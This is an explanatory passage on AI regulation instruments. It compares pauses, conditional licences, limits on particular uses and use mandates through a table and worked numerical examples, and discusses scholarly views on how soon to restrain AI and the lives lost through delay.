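| Instrument | What officials need to know | Who bears the cost of a mistake | How easily officials can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Whether the risk is serious and a delay will reduce it | Everyone who would have benefited | Easily, but use may not recover |
| Conditional licence | What evidence would show that the system is safe | Developers and users if the test is too strict, victims if it is too lax | Easily for a hosted system, hardly at all for open weights |
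| Limit on particular uses | Which uses cause the harm | People who need the banned use, and victims of uses the rule misses | Easily, one use at a time |
| Use mandate | Whether the system works, for whom, and how people can use it well | People who cannot refuse, and those they serve | With difficulty, once organisations have reorganised around it |

A pause needs less detailed knowledge than the other measures, so it suits an emergency. But a pause with a fixed end date may be too long or too short. A licence lets the developer go ahead when the evidence is ready. If that takes six months in the invented example, the developer can offer a safe system for 18 months, which is worth 0.8 × 15 = 12. If it takes 18 months, the licence is worth only 0.8 × 5 = 4, no more than deploying now. A one-year pause would end before anyone knew the answer. (A licensor can also misread the evidence, in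 either direction.)

A limit on particular uses can be better than both if officials choose the right use. Suppose emergency rooms account for a fifth of the benefits but three-quarters of the possible harm. The government bans the system there for a year, allows it elsewhere, and then learns the truth. The expected benefits are 0.8 × (8 + 10) = 14.4 and the expected harm is 3, so the limit is worth 11.4. If officials instead ban a use with a fifth of the benefits but none of the possible harm, the limit is worth 14.4 − 12 = 2.4, which is worse than doing nothing.

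Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar limit for whole industries. Industries where AI could do little damage may adopt it freely, while the others wait until a disaster seems unlikely. In their model, a well-chosen limit is always better than no regulation. A single tax on all AI use may not achieve the same result, because it can't change which industries adopt first. If social media companies profit from AI that spreads false information, they will adopt it early even if that use harms society most.

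A use mandate requires the most knowledge. Suppose useful use would recover to 60% after the pause, making the pause worth 4.8 with no leakage. If the government then orders everyone to use the system, recorded use returns to 100%, but useful use rises to only 65%, which adds 0.4 to the pause's value. If the government gives the order before it knows whether the system is safe, it also exposes people who would have refused the system to any harm it causes. A payment for good results may raise useful use more, and people can still decline.

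### Restraint before the evidence is in

A government can lift a restraint on AI that it imposed too early, but Barnett warns that if it waits too long, it may lose the power to impose one. Gan points out that a late pause can't make up for the risks people have already faced. Waiting for companies to restrain themselves is also risky. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt AI too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage it causes.

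This is a good argument for restraint when the possible harm is severe and permanent. But lifting a restraint doesn't always undo its effects, because some users may not return. A government that acts alone may also achieve little. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, think regulation could prevent AI from greatly accelerating economic growth, but that this would generally require lasting global cooperation, which may be infeasible.

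*Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build up their capacity to regulate AI now, because acting too early may stifle innovation and acting too late may leave them unable to govern at all. For example, they might hire testers and pass something like the AI Kill Switch Act. An unused emergency power is far less disruptive than a pause. Building this capacity is probably better than pausing if warning signs are likely to appear before a catastrophe, but not if the catastrophe would come without warning.

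### The people who cannot wait

Delaying AI can lead to more deaths if AI helps to cure diseases. If AI cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, as in Jones's example, each year of delay would mean five more deaths per 1,000 people. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and mostly favours speed. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another critic objects that Bostrom compares AI to risky surgery but leaves out whether the patient agrees to the operation.

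The same arithmetic can also favour a pause. If a year's pause lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it saves ten lives per 1,000 on average, twice the five lost to the delay, even if future generations count for nothing. If it lowers the chance by only 0.2 points, it saves two lives per 1,000 and still loses five. The decision therefore depends on how much a year's pause lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

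Most AI systems can't cause extinction, and for these a long pause is harder to justify. A hospital can switch off a faulty scan reader, but if the software is good, pausing it for a year would mean doctors miss tumours they could have caught.
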